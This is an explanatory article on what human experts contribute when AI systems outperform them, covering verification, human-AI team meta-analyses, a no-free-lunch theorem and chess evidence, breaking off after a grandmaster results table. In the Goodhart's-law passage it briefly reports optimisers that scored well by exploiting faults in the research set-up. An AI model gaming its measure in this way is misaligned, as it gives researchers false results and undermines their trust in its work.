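# What experts do when AI outperforms them: setting goals, interpreting results and turning machine findings into understanding

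## The parts of expert work and what it means for a machine to be better

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some expert tasks better than the best human experts. Chess programs have been stronger than the best grandmasters for years, and in May 2026 a system from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture in geometry. This is usually called superhuman performance, which means doing better than the best people on a stated task, by a stated measure. The task need not be a whole job. A mathematician or a physician also decides what to work on, judges whether an answer is right, works out what it means and explains it to other people. The debate over the future of experts is largely about who will do this other work once machines produce better answers.

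Most of these systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers that govern this arithmetic, adjusting them on examples until the outputs are right. Each number contributes a little to many outputs, so reading the numbers doesn't explain why the network produced a particular one. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, and further training enables it to answer questions, write programs and draft proofs.

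An agent is an AI system, now usually built around a language model, that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little or no human input along the way. *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* (Lynch, 2026) describes how James Zou at Stanford University asked a group of agents to design molecules that bind to new variants of the COVID virus. The agents held their own group meetings and had antibody designs within days. Zou's laboratory then made the antibodies and found that they bound better than earlier human designs.

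### Five parts of a job

A planner designing a new bus timetable for a town starts by choosing the question. Asking for the quickest average journey leads to a different timetable from asking how to keep every wait under twenty minutes. The planner produces candidate answers by drafting timetables, and checks whether the connections work and the drivers get their legal breaks. Interpreting a draft means working out what its results mean, for instance that the average journey has dropped by four minutes because the evening service to the hospital has gone. The planner also has to explain the result to drivers, residents and councillors, well enough that a successor can alter the timetable when a school moves.

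These parts don't always happen in order. A failed check sends the planner back to the drafting, and sometimes back to the question. Other writers divide the work differently. *AI, Humans, and Data Science* (2025) divides a data project into planning, execution and "activation", which means turning the analysis into something its audience can use. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) describe eight phases of research, including the supervision of new researchers. In the bus example, that supervision is part of everything the planner does. They add that the work is divided between humans and AI within each phase. For example, an AI may propose a hundred research questions, while a named person picks one and is accountable for the choice.

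In the geometry result of May 2026, a person chose the question, a machine found the answer, and people did most of the work that followed. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and had conjectured a limit. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by itself. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a group of outside mathematicians that included Noga Alon and Tim Gowers then checked the proof, simplified it and put it in context.

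### Better at what, and by which measure

Whether "AI can do research mathematics" is true depends on details the sentence leaves out. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) rewrites it to show what must be specified: some tools, at some expense, with some human supervision, can do some tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. People who seem to disagree about the claim often have different details in mind.

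Tao cites one test that provides most of these details. For the second round of First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online. Four AI systems tried the problems, and experts refereed the answers. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. This is a strong result for answering questions that someone else has posed. The success rate combines all four systems, so it may be higher than that of any one of them. The test also didn't measure whether a machine would have identified these problems as worth posing.

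A machine can be far ahead of people on one part of a job and behind on another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which the company asks its Claude models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. By April 2026 the best model made the code run about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this part of research. It also reports that Claude is still far behind people in choosing goals, which the speed test didn't require because Anthropic had already set the goal and the measure of success.

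Somebody has to pick that measure, and a bad choice can spoil the result. A machine that searches for answers needs an objective function, a number to make as large or as small as possible. If the town's software minimises the average journey time, it can lower the average by dropping the outlying villages, whose passengers have the longest journeys, and so make the bus service worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which Tao quotes in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He expects AI to cause this problem more than people do, partly because generative systems optimise for output that looks satisfactory, and partly because the industry earns money from scores it can quote. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, includes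 optimisers that scored well by exploiting faults in the research set-up, and it still took an expert to tell these exploits from breakthroughs.

Tao considers what the goal of mathematics should include. If the goal is only to solve as many open problems as possible, the field gets a stream of wrong proofs, so the goal has to include verification. If correct proofs then pile up that nobody can follow, it also has to include clear writing. He adds digestion, in which other mathematicians simplify a result, explain it and absorb it into their own work, and finally a place in the textbooks, often with a better proof than the original. Solving problems used to be a fair proxy for all of this because the people who solved one usually learned something and taught it to others, but it can stop being one when a machine only solves the problems.

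### Verified, interpretable, understood

The planner may run a simulation and find that the software's timetable works, with every bus in the right place. The planner may also be able to follow how the software arrived at it. Knowing why the timetable works, and what would happen if the bridge closed, is a third achievement. People often treat these three as one, but each can occur without the others.

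A result is verified when somebody has established that it is correct, whether or not anyone knows why. Heidari and Mohseni count a scientific claim as verified once it has passed a check that its field accepts, such as an independent replication. Mathematics has a stricter form of verification that uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker. An author writes the proof in Lean's notation, and a small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. As Tao puts it, the correctness of a proof that passes no longer depends on the reputation or diligence of its author. Lean guarantees that the statement in the file follows from the axioms, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the intended theorem.

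A system is interpretable to the extent that people can trace how it got from input to output, and a research field is trying to make neural networks more interpretable. Carter (2026), in *The Legibility Problem*, treats this as a separate matter from whether people can make sense of what the system produces. Nobody can tell from the network of OpenAI's model why it took the approach it did, yet mathematicians could follow the resulting proof well enough to simplify it. Conversely, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in the 1970s that four colours are enough for any map, they used a computer program that people could read line by line, but it checked more cases than anyone could go through. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof or only good evidence that the theorem was true. According to Heidari and Mohseni, they eventually accepted it as a proof partly because people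 had devised the overall strategy and understood it.

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, doubt that examining a machine's internals is the best way to learn from it, since students don't learn what a teacher knows by examining the teacher's neurons. Krenn and Champion would rather build systems that teach with examples, diagrams and exercises.

People understand a result when they can explain why it holds, predict what would change if its conditions changed, and use its ideas elsewhere. Krenn and Champion take their criterion for understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who say that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. Krenn's group applied this criterion in a program called Theseus, which designs quantum optics experiments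 and reduces each design to a simple graph. The group saw at once from one graph why a method of producing entangled particles worked, and they extended the method to more complicated quantum states that they had not asked the program about.

Heidari and Mohseni apply the requirement to a community, since no individual understands all of a science. Its members must be able to explain the claim, challenge it and reject it if need be, and keep the skills to carry on without the AI system that produced it. One objection is that scientists have always trusted their colleagues' results. They reply that a colleague can answer questions about a result, but nobody can do so for a machine's result that no person understands.

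Opaque results, which people can use or verify but not explain, existed before AI. Millions of people take the diabetes drug metformin, which has been around for more than seventy years, yet Carter points out that its mechanism is still not fully clear. He thinks AI may produce many more such results, and may do so without the long chain of human experiments that led to metformin.

### Two meanings of complementarity

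People who hope that experts and machines will complement each other may mean either augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, or synergy, where the two together also do better than the AI alone. Suppose the planner's timetables score 60 out of 100, the software's score 80, and the ones they make together score 75. This is augmentation without synergy, because the software has helped the planner but the town would get a better timetable from the software alone. Experiments often show this pattern.

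In the other meaning, which comes from economics, an input is a complement to AI if it becomes more valuable as AI gets cheaper or better. Once drafting a timetable costs almost nothing, the town may order twenty drafts for different purposes and pay more than before for someone who can say which purpose matters. That person's judgment can become more valuable even if their changes to the drafts would only make them worse.

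*Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes how machines took over the spinning of yarn in the 1760s, decades before they took over weaving. Cheap yarn and high demand made hand-loom weavers prosper, and new people joined the trade, until power looms arrived in the early 1800s. In *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, the economist Benno Torgler (2026) sees a similar scarcity in research today, where papers, code and figures are becoming abundant but judgment that somebody will answer for is not. (In economists' formal models, "judgment" means only deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.) The weavers did well only while no machine could weave, so scientists' prospects depend a good deal on whether machines can learn to judge.

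### What people expect to be left with

Many scientists now broadly agree that as machines take over producing answers and catching errors, people will move to deciding what is worth finding, judging what it means and explaining it to everyone else. Le Cong of Stanford, who co-founded a company that builds AI for laboratories, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that scientists should frame the objectives, interpret the results, set the constraints and govern the risks. He compared this to self-driving cars, where people choose the destination but need not always drive. At the conference Lynch reported on, the astrophysicist Risa Wechsler said that AI changes which problems scientists can tackle, but not which ones matter. Krenn and Champion expect people to remain the "strategic leaders" of science, and *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) calls the framing of meaningful questions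 "deeply human".

The reasons behind these statements differ, and so does the evidence that would count against them. Cong argues partly from AI's present faults. He thinks an AI left to interpret everything will start making things up, so a more reliable system would weaken his case. Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than researchers at the core tasks of science, and they still want people to choose the questions and have the final say on what results mean. They see this as a matter of authority, and argue that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace holding the vote. Comparing performance can test whether human direction or interpretation improves the outcome, but it cannot refute their argument about authority, which does not depend on people doing the job better.

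People learn to judge results by producing them, and holders of this view acknowledge the difficulty this creates. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects scientists to move from execution to "orchestration and oversight", but asks where their expertise will come from once they no longer work on hard problems first-hand.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a bleaker form of the same future in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in *Nature*. Its superior minds are "metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them as embryos. They share their findings by a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use, and human journals print poor translations. No ordinary human has submitted original research for 25 years. Some scientists have quit. The rest practise what the story calls hermeneutics: they decipher metahuman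 papers, take metahuman devices apart to find the physics inside, and point detectors at a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert. The narrator defends this as real science and suggests that humans may notice uses that metahumans overlook, because their concerns differ. Chiang's scientists still interpret findings, but metahumans decide what gets studied. Krenn and Champion believe that science is on the verge of such a world, and their teaching machines are meant to avoid it.

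The rival view is that machines will take over these parts as well. The philosopher Paul Humphreys described an "automated scenario", in which computers take over science completely, more than a decade before Brandon Boesch's essay *More-than-human science* returned to the idea. Carter expects that AI scientists will probably do better without people, as chess programs came to do. He grants that science is the harder case, because a stronger scientific mind might replace the concepts people use to describe the world, while no chess program can change how the pieces move. Anthropic calls research taste a human advantage "for now" and suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire it, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. It also says that nobody knows whether present training methods can produce it.

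The essay in The Transmitter is the most specific. It lists five jobs for human scientists and the condition under which each would end. People will choose the questions until AI knows better than they do what humans want answered, and will turn vague ideas into testable ones until AI reasons better about concepts. They will do the physical work in experiments until robots have better hands. They will validate results and pick out the important ones for as long as readers trust people more than machines to do so, which could continue even after people lose any advantage in skill. In the essay's account, pure mathematicians may soon lose their work to machines, as spinners did, while biologists may first get a boom, as weavers did, before machines take over their work too. The essay estimates that this will take 30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks.

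## What 106 experiments found about people and AI deciding together

Many forecasts about experts are based on the assumption that a machine's answers improve when a person reviews them. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to people alone, to an AI alone and to people working with the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that did all three, which means it combines their results into one estimate.

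The three researchers searched for papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and followed citations to others. To qualify, a paper had to report an original experiment in English, with numerical scores for the humans, the AI and the combination, and enough statistics to calculate the differences. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, because many experiments tested several kinds of AI help or used several measures of success. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers, who do short paid jobs online. The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices and writing code.

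The experiments scored performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference to a common measure, Hedges' g. This is the combination's average score minus the average score of whatever it is compared with, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. A small correction adjusts for small samples. If scores on a 100-point test have a standard deviation of 10, a combination that averages 5 points less than the AI alone has a g of −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

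To test for synergy, the researchers compared the combination with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better in that experiment. The pooled g was −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with humans alone, the combination did better, with a g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). This is augmentation without synergy, as with the planner whose timetables improved but stayed worse than the software's. The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because gains were larger in smaller experiments, a common sign that successes are easier to publish. The synergy results didn't show this pattern.

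The results behind these averages varied widely. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, people and AI together beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. Results differed by the type of task and by whether the human or the AI was better at it alone.

| Comparisons | Number | g against the better of human or AI (95% interval) | g against the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
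| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 |
| Creating | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 |

Deciding meant choosing among set options or giving a number, while creating meant producing something open-ended, such as a text. The gain for creating could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need insight with routine filling-in, which an AI can take over.

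When the AI alone outperformed people alone, which is the most relevant case for experts whom a machine has overtaken, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone by a medium-sized margin. Much research at the time focused on having the AI explain its answers or state its confidence, but neither made a detectable difference to synergy.

### Fake hotel reviews and bird photographs

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this split with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* by Cabrera et al. (2023). In one, crowdworkers read 30 reviews of Chicago hotels and judged whether each was written by a real guest or by someone paid to invent it. In the other, they sorted 30 photographs of birds into ten species. About 25 people did each version of each task.

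The researchers simulated the AI and fixed its answers so that it got 22 of the 30 items (73%) right, but they told participants it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 3 of 10 items from two difficult groups. In the review task, these groups were very short texts and texts with many exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers. Some participants also saw a note on each difficult item giving the AI's accuracy for items of that type.

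On the reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. On the birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. The combined scores appear to come from participants who saw the notes, since only they did significantly better overall than people without any AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone says that people who outperform the AI on their own are probably also better at knowing whether to believe the AI or themselves.

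The bird task fits this idea. Participants who saw the AI's answers without the notes did worse on the woodpeckers than people who had no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. Those who saw the notes corrected the mistakes because they could tell the woodpeckers apart.

Participants did no better on the difficult reviews when they had the notes, even though using the notes took no skill at spotting fakes. Each review was either genuine or fake, so where the AI was right only 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer would have been right 80% of the time. A participant who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed it on the difficult ones would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, and easily beaten the AI. Cabrera et al. think that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know what to do about it.

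### When an override helps

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person is right in 70, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 63 cases and both are wrong in 3. They disagree in the other 34, and the AI is right in 27 of those and the person in 7.

A person who overrides the AI in every disagreement gets 70 cases right, the same as without the AI. Someone who tosses a coin at each disagreement gets 80 on average. But a person who overrides only eight times, and is right in five of them, gains five cases and loses three, which raises the total from 90 to 92. Overrides improve the result only if more than half of them are right, and the person is right in only about a fifth of the disagreements, so the person helps only by knowing when to override.

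This gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right in 99 of 100 cases and the person is still right in 70, they disagree in about 30, and the person is right in fewer than one of those on average.

The same arithmetic suggests another reason why combinations did better when the human was the stronger partner. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the human made the final decision. People who mostly stick to their own opinion lose little if they are right more often than the AI, but a lot if the AI is right more often. This can explain smaller losses but not gains, which also require people to accept some of the AI's corrections.

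People over-rely on a machine when they accept its wrong answers and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. A better AI can increase over-reliance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Accurate advice can also fail to help. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a language model identified 90% of false political headlines. Seeing its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false, but seeing fact checks written by humans did.

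Both problems can occur in the same people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had 1,501 online participants judge 30 factual statements each. Participants could search the web, and they saw a probability that each statement was true, derived from GPT-4o, a leading language model in mid-2024. They were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time by copying the AI.

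The near-tie came from two opposite effects. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people judged it correctly 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to copy its answer. They didn't, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out for themselves, rather than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated certainly true than on those it rated at 50%, so they relied on it to save effort but gave its answer too little weight.

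### The "no free lunch" theorem

Settling disagreements by a fixed rule, such as following whichever partner is more confident, might avoid these human failings but does not guarantee better decisions. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this holds even when neither partner is overconfident.

The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions, with accuracy measured as the share of correct answers. Each partner gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The partners are calibrated, which means, for example, that the answer is "yes" in 70% of the cases to which a partner gives 70%. A rule uses only these probabilities to return "yes" or "no", and it always gives the same answer for the same probabilities. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *less* accurate partner in every possible situation.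 Although this is a low bar, they prove that every reliable rule amounts to always following the same partner, except when another partner is completely certain.

For any other rule, the proof constructs a situation in which the rule does worse than every partner. The same method gives a small example with 64 cases, of which 58 are "yes" and 6 are "no". A person doubts five of the 64 cases, gives each a 40% chance of "yes", and so answers "no", which is right for three of them. An AI does the same with five different cases and is also right about three. Each partner answers "yes" to everything else and gets 59 of the 64 right. Wherever one has doubts, the other is at least 90% sure of "yes", so following the more confident partner means always answering "yes", which gets only 58 right. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

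Someone who knew that the doubter is right whenever the other partner gives 90% and wrong whenever the other gives 100% could get all 64 right. No one could learn this from the probabilities alone, because in a different situation the same pair of numbers could go with the opposite answer. According to Peng and colleagues, successful methods for combining opinions either rely on errors being independent or learn from past cases when to trust whom. People may assume independence that isn't there, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiologists.

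The exception allows one form of collaboration, in which one partner makes the decisions and the other steps in only when certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the other partner's disagreement may be a sign that this is one of the 5% of cases where the confident partner is wrong. So if a more accurate machine makes the decisions, an expert could safely correct its obvious mistakes, but other corrections wouldn't be guaranteed to help.

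A rule for combining judgments may still work well in a particular clinic or office without a guarantee, and people there can collect past cases to find out whether theirs does. The theorem therefore does not imply that combinations will usually fail. It also assumes that performance is scored by counting right answers. If the score is instead the squared error of the probabilities, averaging the two partners' probabilities is never worse than the worse partner.

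### What the experiments left out

The AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis are old by now, since its search for studies ended in June 2023. In 65 of the 370 comparisons, the AI was simulated, as it was in the bird task. The pooled g for synergy rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as a possible sign of progress, but the 2023 figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

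The experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong, which they needed to know to override it usefully. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right.

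Only ten of the studies gave such feedback. When the AI explained its answers, g for synergy was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. The evidence is thin, since only 24 comparisons had both explanations and feedback, and the interval around 0.30 includes zero. No study varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for the result.

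Average scores can also hide rare but serious errors. A referee objected in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that institutions want people in high-stakes decisions because they worry about these errors, and that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in their published paper that a person who prevents such errors may be worth having even if the AI is more accurate on average, and they propose scores that weight each error by its severity. Most of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, so they cannot show whether people catch the serious errors.

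The experiments hardly tested the work that many people expect experts to keep. To obtain comparable scores, the experimenters chose the question and the measure of success. Participants mostly supplied answers, and did not have to decide what was worth asking or what a surprising answer meant. The inclusion rules also excluded tasks that a human and an AI can do together but one of them cannot do alone. The −0.23 result therefore provides evidence about correcting a machine's answers, but hardly any about directing the machine.

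### Newer models, same pattern

On average, the pattern has held with newer models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a new meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and keep up to date. It covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. By 26 October 2026 it included 420 papers. Combinations of humans and AI again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers among them.

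The agents may have made mistakes in choosing or reading papers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. When a second AI reviewed decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, it agreed with 83% of them. The new meta-analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so it probably contains few experiments with the latest models. Still, a similar result from a nearly separate set of studies makes it unlikely that the 2024 finding held only for older AI.

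Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report a clear exception. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. People with GPT-4o did better than either, and Riedl and Weidmann put the gain over working alone at 24 percentage points. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which got only 39% right alone, raised people's scores by 16 points. Participants also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

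Being able to converse with the AI seems to have mattered. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which participants saw the AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. People using the AI did well on average, but they scored lower than people working alone on every item the AI got wrong. In the conversations, the people who gained most were better than others at working out what information the AI had, but no better at solving problems alone. GPT-4o got 29% of the questions wrong, however, so people had far more errors to correct than they would with a current model on questions of this kind.

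Conversation did not produce synergy in *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), where teams had to reproduce a target layout from instructions. Human-AI teams finished further from the target than teams of two AIs. People described the layout piece by piece, whereas most of the models described all of it in their first instruction, and people were especially poor at conveying the proportions of individual elements. Because the target was fixed, the experiment tested how well people communicate a goal rather than how well they choose one.

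### Handing over whole cases

An organisation can give some cases to an AI and the rest to people, instead of having them work on every case together. In the new meta-analysis, experiments that divided the work in some way showed more synergy, although they may differ from the others in other ways too. Only 3 of the 106 earlier experiments had fixed a division of labour in advance. In one of them, by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues, an AI sorted images and predicted how well a human would do on each. It kept the images on which it was more confident than it expected the human to be, and passed the others to the human. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for the human alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people who edited an AI's summaries produced slightly worse summaries than people who wrote their own.

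Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested such a division in a second round of their fact-checking experiment. GPT-4o decided the statements it gave less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true, and people judged the rest, where it was unsure. This was more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI alone or to people alone. Showing people the AI's estimates for the statements they judged added almost nothing to accuracy.

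Somebody still has to decide how sure an AI must be before it may act alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that experts grade a sample of the AI's answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The organisation then automates as many cases as it can while keeping the error rate among the automated answers below a set limit, and sends the rest to the experts. The experts split their time between difficult cases and measuring how well the AI performs.

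The accuracy gained from such a division depends on how often the AI is unsure. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o in their fact-checking system with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best arrangement would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.

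## Chess and Go after machines became stronger than every player

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former Go world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Few other experts have had machines stronger than themselves for so long. The evidence about chess and Go players is also unusually good, because they record every move and a stronger program can grade each one afterwards.

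ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* puts chess programs, or engines, at about 3,600 on the Elo rating scale and the best human players a little above 2,800. With a rating lead of 800, the stronger side can expect to score about 99% of the available points. The comparison is rough because engines get their ratings mostly by playing each other.

### Two amateurs with three computers

For some years after Deep Blue, a person could still improve an engine's play. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes first trying this in León, Spain, in 1998, in a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a computer running the engine of his choice. They used the engines to check for blunders, so they could concentrate on long-term plans. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With the computers they drew 3–3,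 because Kasparov's advantage in calculation no longer counted.

In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Experiments on people and AI rarely find this kind of synergy when the AI is the stronger partner.

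Several groups of grandmasters took part, but two American amateurs using three computers won. According to Kasparov, they were skilled at "coaching" their machines to look very deeply into particular positions. He concluded that weak players with machines and a better process could beat a strong computer, and even strong players who had machines but a worse process.

This conclusion comes from a single tournament, and a few lucky games can decide a tournament. The winners also had three computers, so their process wasn't the only thing that set them apart. The more general result is better supported, because many teams beat the engines of 2005 by directing them. The amateurs mainly chose what the machines should examine, whereas people in most of the experiments reviewed finished answers.

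### When the advantage ended

The best evidence on how long this lasted comes from correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that until recently he could win by doing more research than his opponents.

In one of Edwards's games, the engines of the time recommended castling, which would have left him a pawn ahead. But his opponent could then have blocked the position and drawn. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a different endgame, which he won. The engines couldn't calculate far enough ahead to distinguish the two endgames. In a 2017 game, he played a bishop move that seems to lose a piece and whose strength becomes clear only several moves later. He had found the idea himself and checked it with a computer before the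 game began.

Edwards says that neural-network engines then changed everything. He became champion with only two more wins than losses in the final, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Decades earlier, Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses.

Another game from Edwards's final shows how hard it had become to win. He had a four-step plan to make his opponent, Sergey Osipov, push a pawn to a square where it would weaken his own position. After 37 moves, the pawn had gone only part of the way. Edwards believed he could force it further, but this would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried another approach, but the game was still drawn.

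The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all in draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

The people may still contribute something despite these draws. Both sides have engines, and chess may be a draw when both play well, so a small human improvement might never change a result. The final also has no engines playing alone for comparison. But nobody in it has yet won a game through better judgment or a better process. If Edwards is right about the cause, the human advantage lasted for about twenty years after Deep Blue and then disappeared within a few.

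### Finding new ideas inside AlphaZero

Players who can't improve an engine's moves may still learn from them. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network takes a position as input, rates the possible moves and estimates who will win. A search then follows the promising moves several steps ahead, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

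*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts emerged in AlphaZero's network during training. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

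When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations. One layer that Schut and colleagues studied produces 16,384 of them. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

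To find such weights without knowing the concept in advance, the researchers used AlphaZero's choices. For a given position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for weights that score the preferred line higher at every step. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 1 and 4 in a rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would work, because they give 5 for the preferred line and 1 for the other. The researchers also looked for weights that score the rejected line higher, since a good plan may work by avoiding something.

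Many sets of weights can meet these conditions. The researchers chose the set with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most weights at zero. This fits their definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. The method can miss concepts that the network stores in a more complicated form than a single direction.

Researchers compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters to decide where to look for new chess ideas. In one layer of AlphaZero's network, which had 16,384 activations, positions from its own games varied in 8,269 independent directions, while positions from human games varied in 7,857. This suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something that human games lacked. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers also concentrated on positions where two strong versions of it produced different best moves.

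Most of the candidates were useless or already known, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another program learn it?** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same early version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
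- **Is it new to people?** They tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

"New" here means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of grandmasters' games, so some player may have had the idea before.

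### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, without any explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers had divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

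| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

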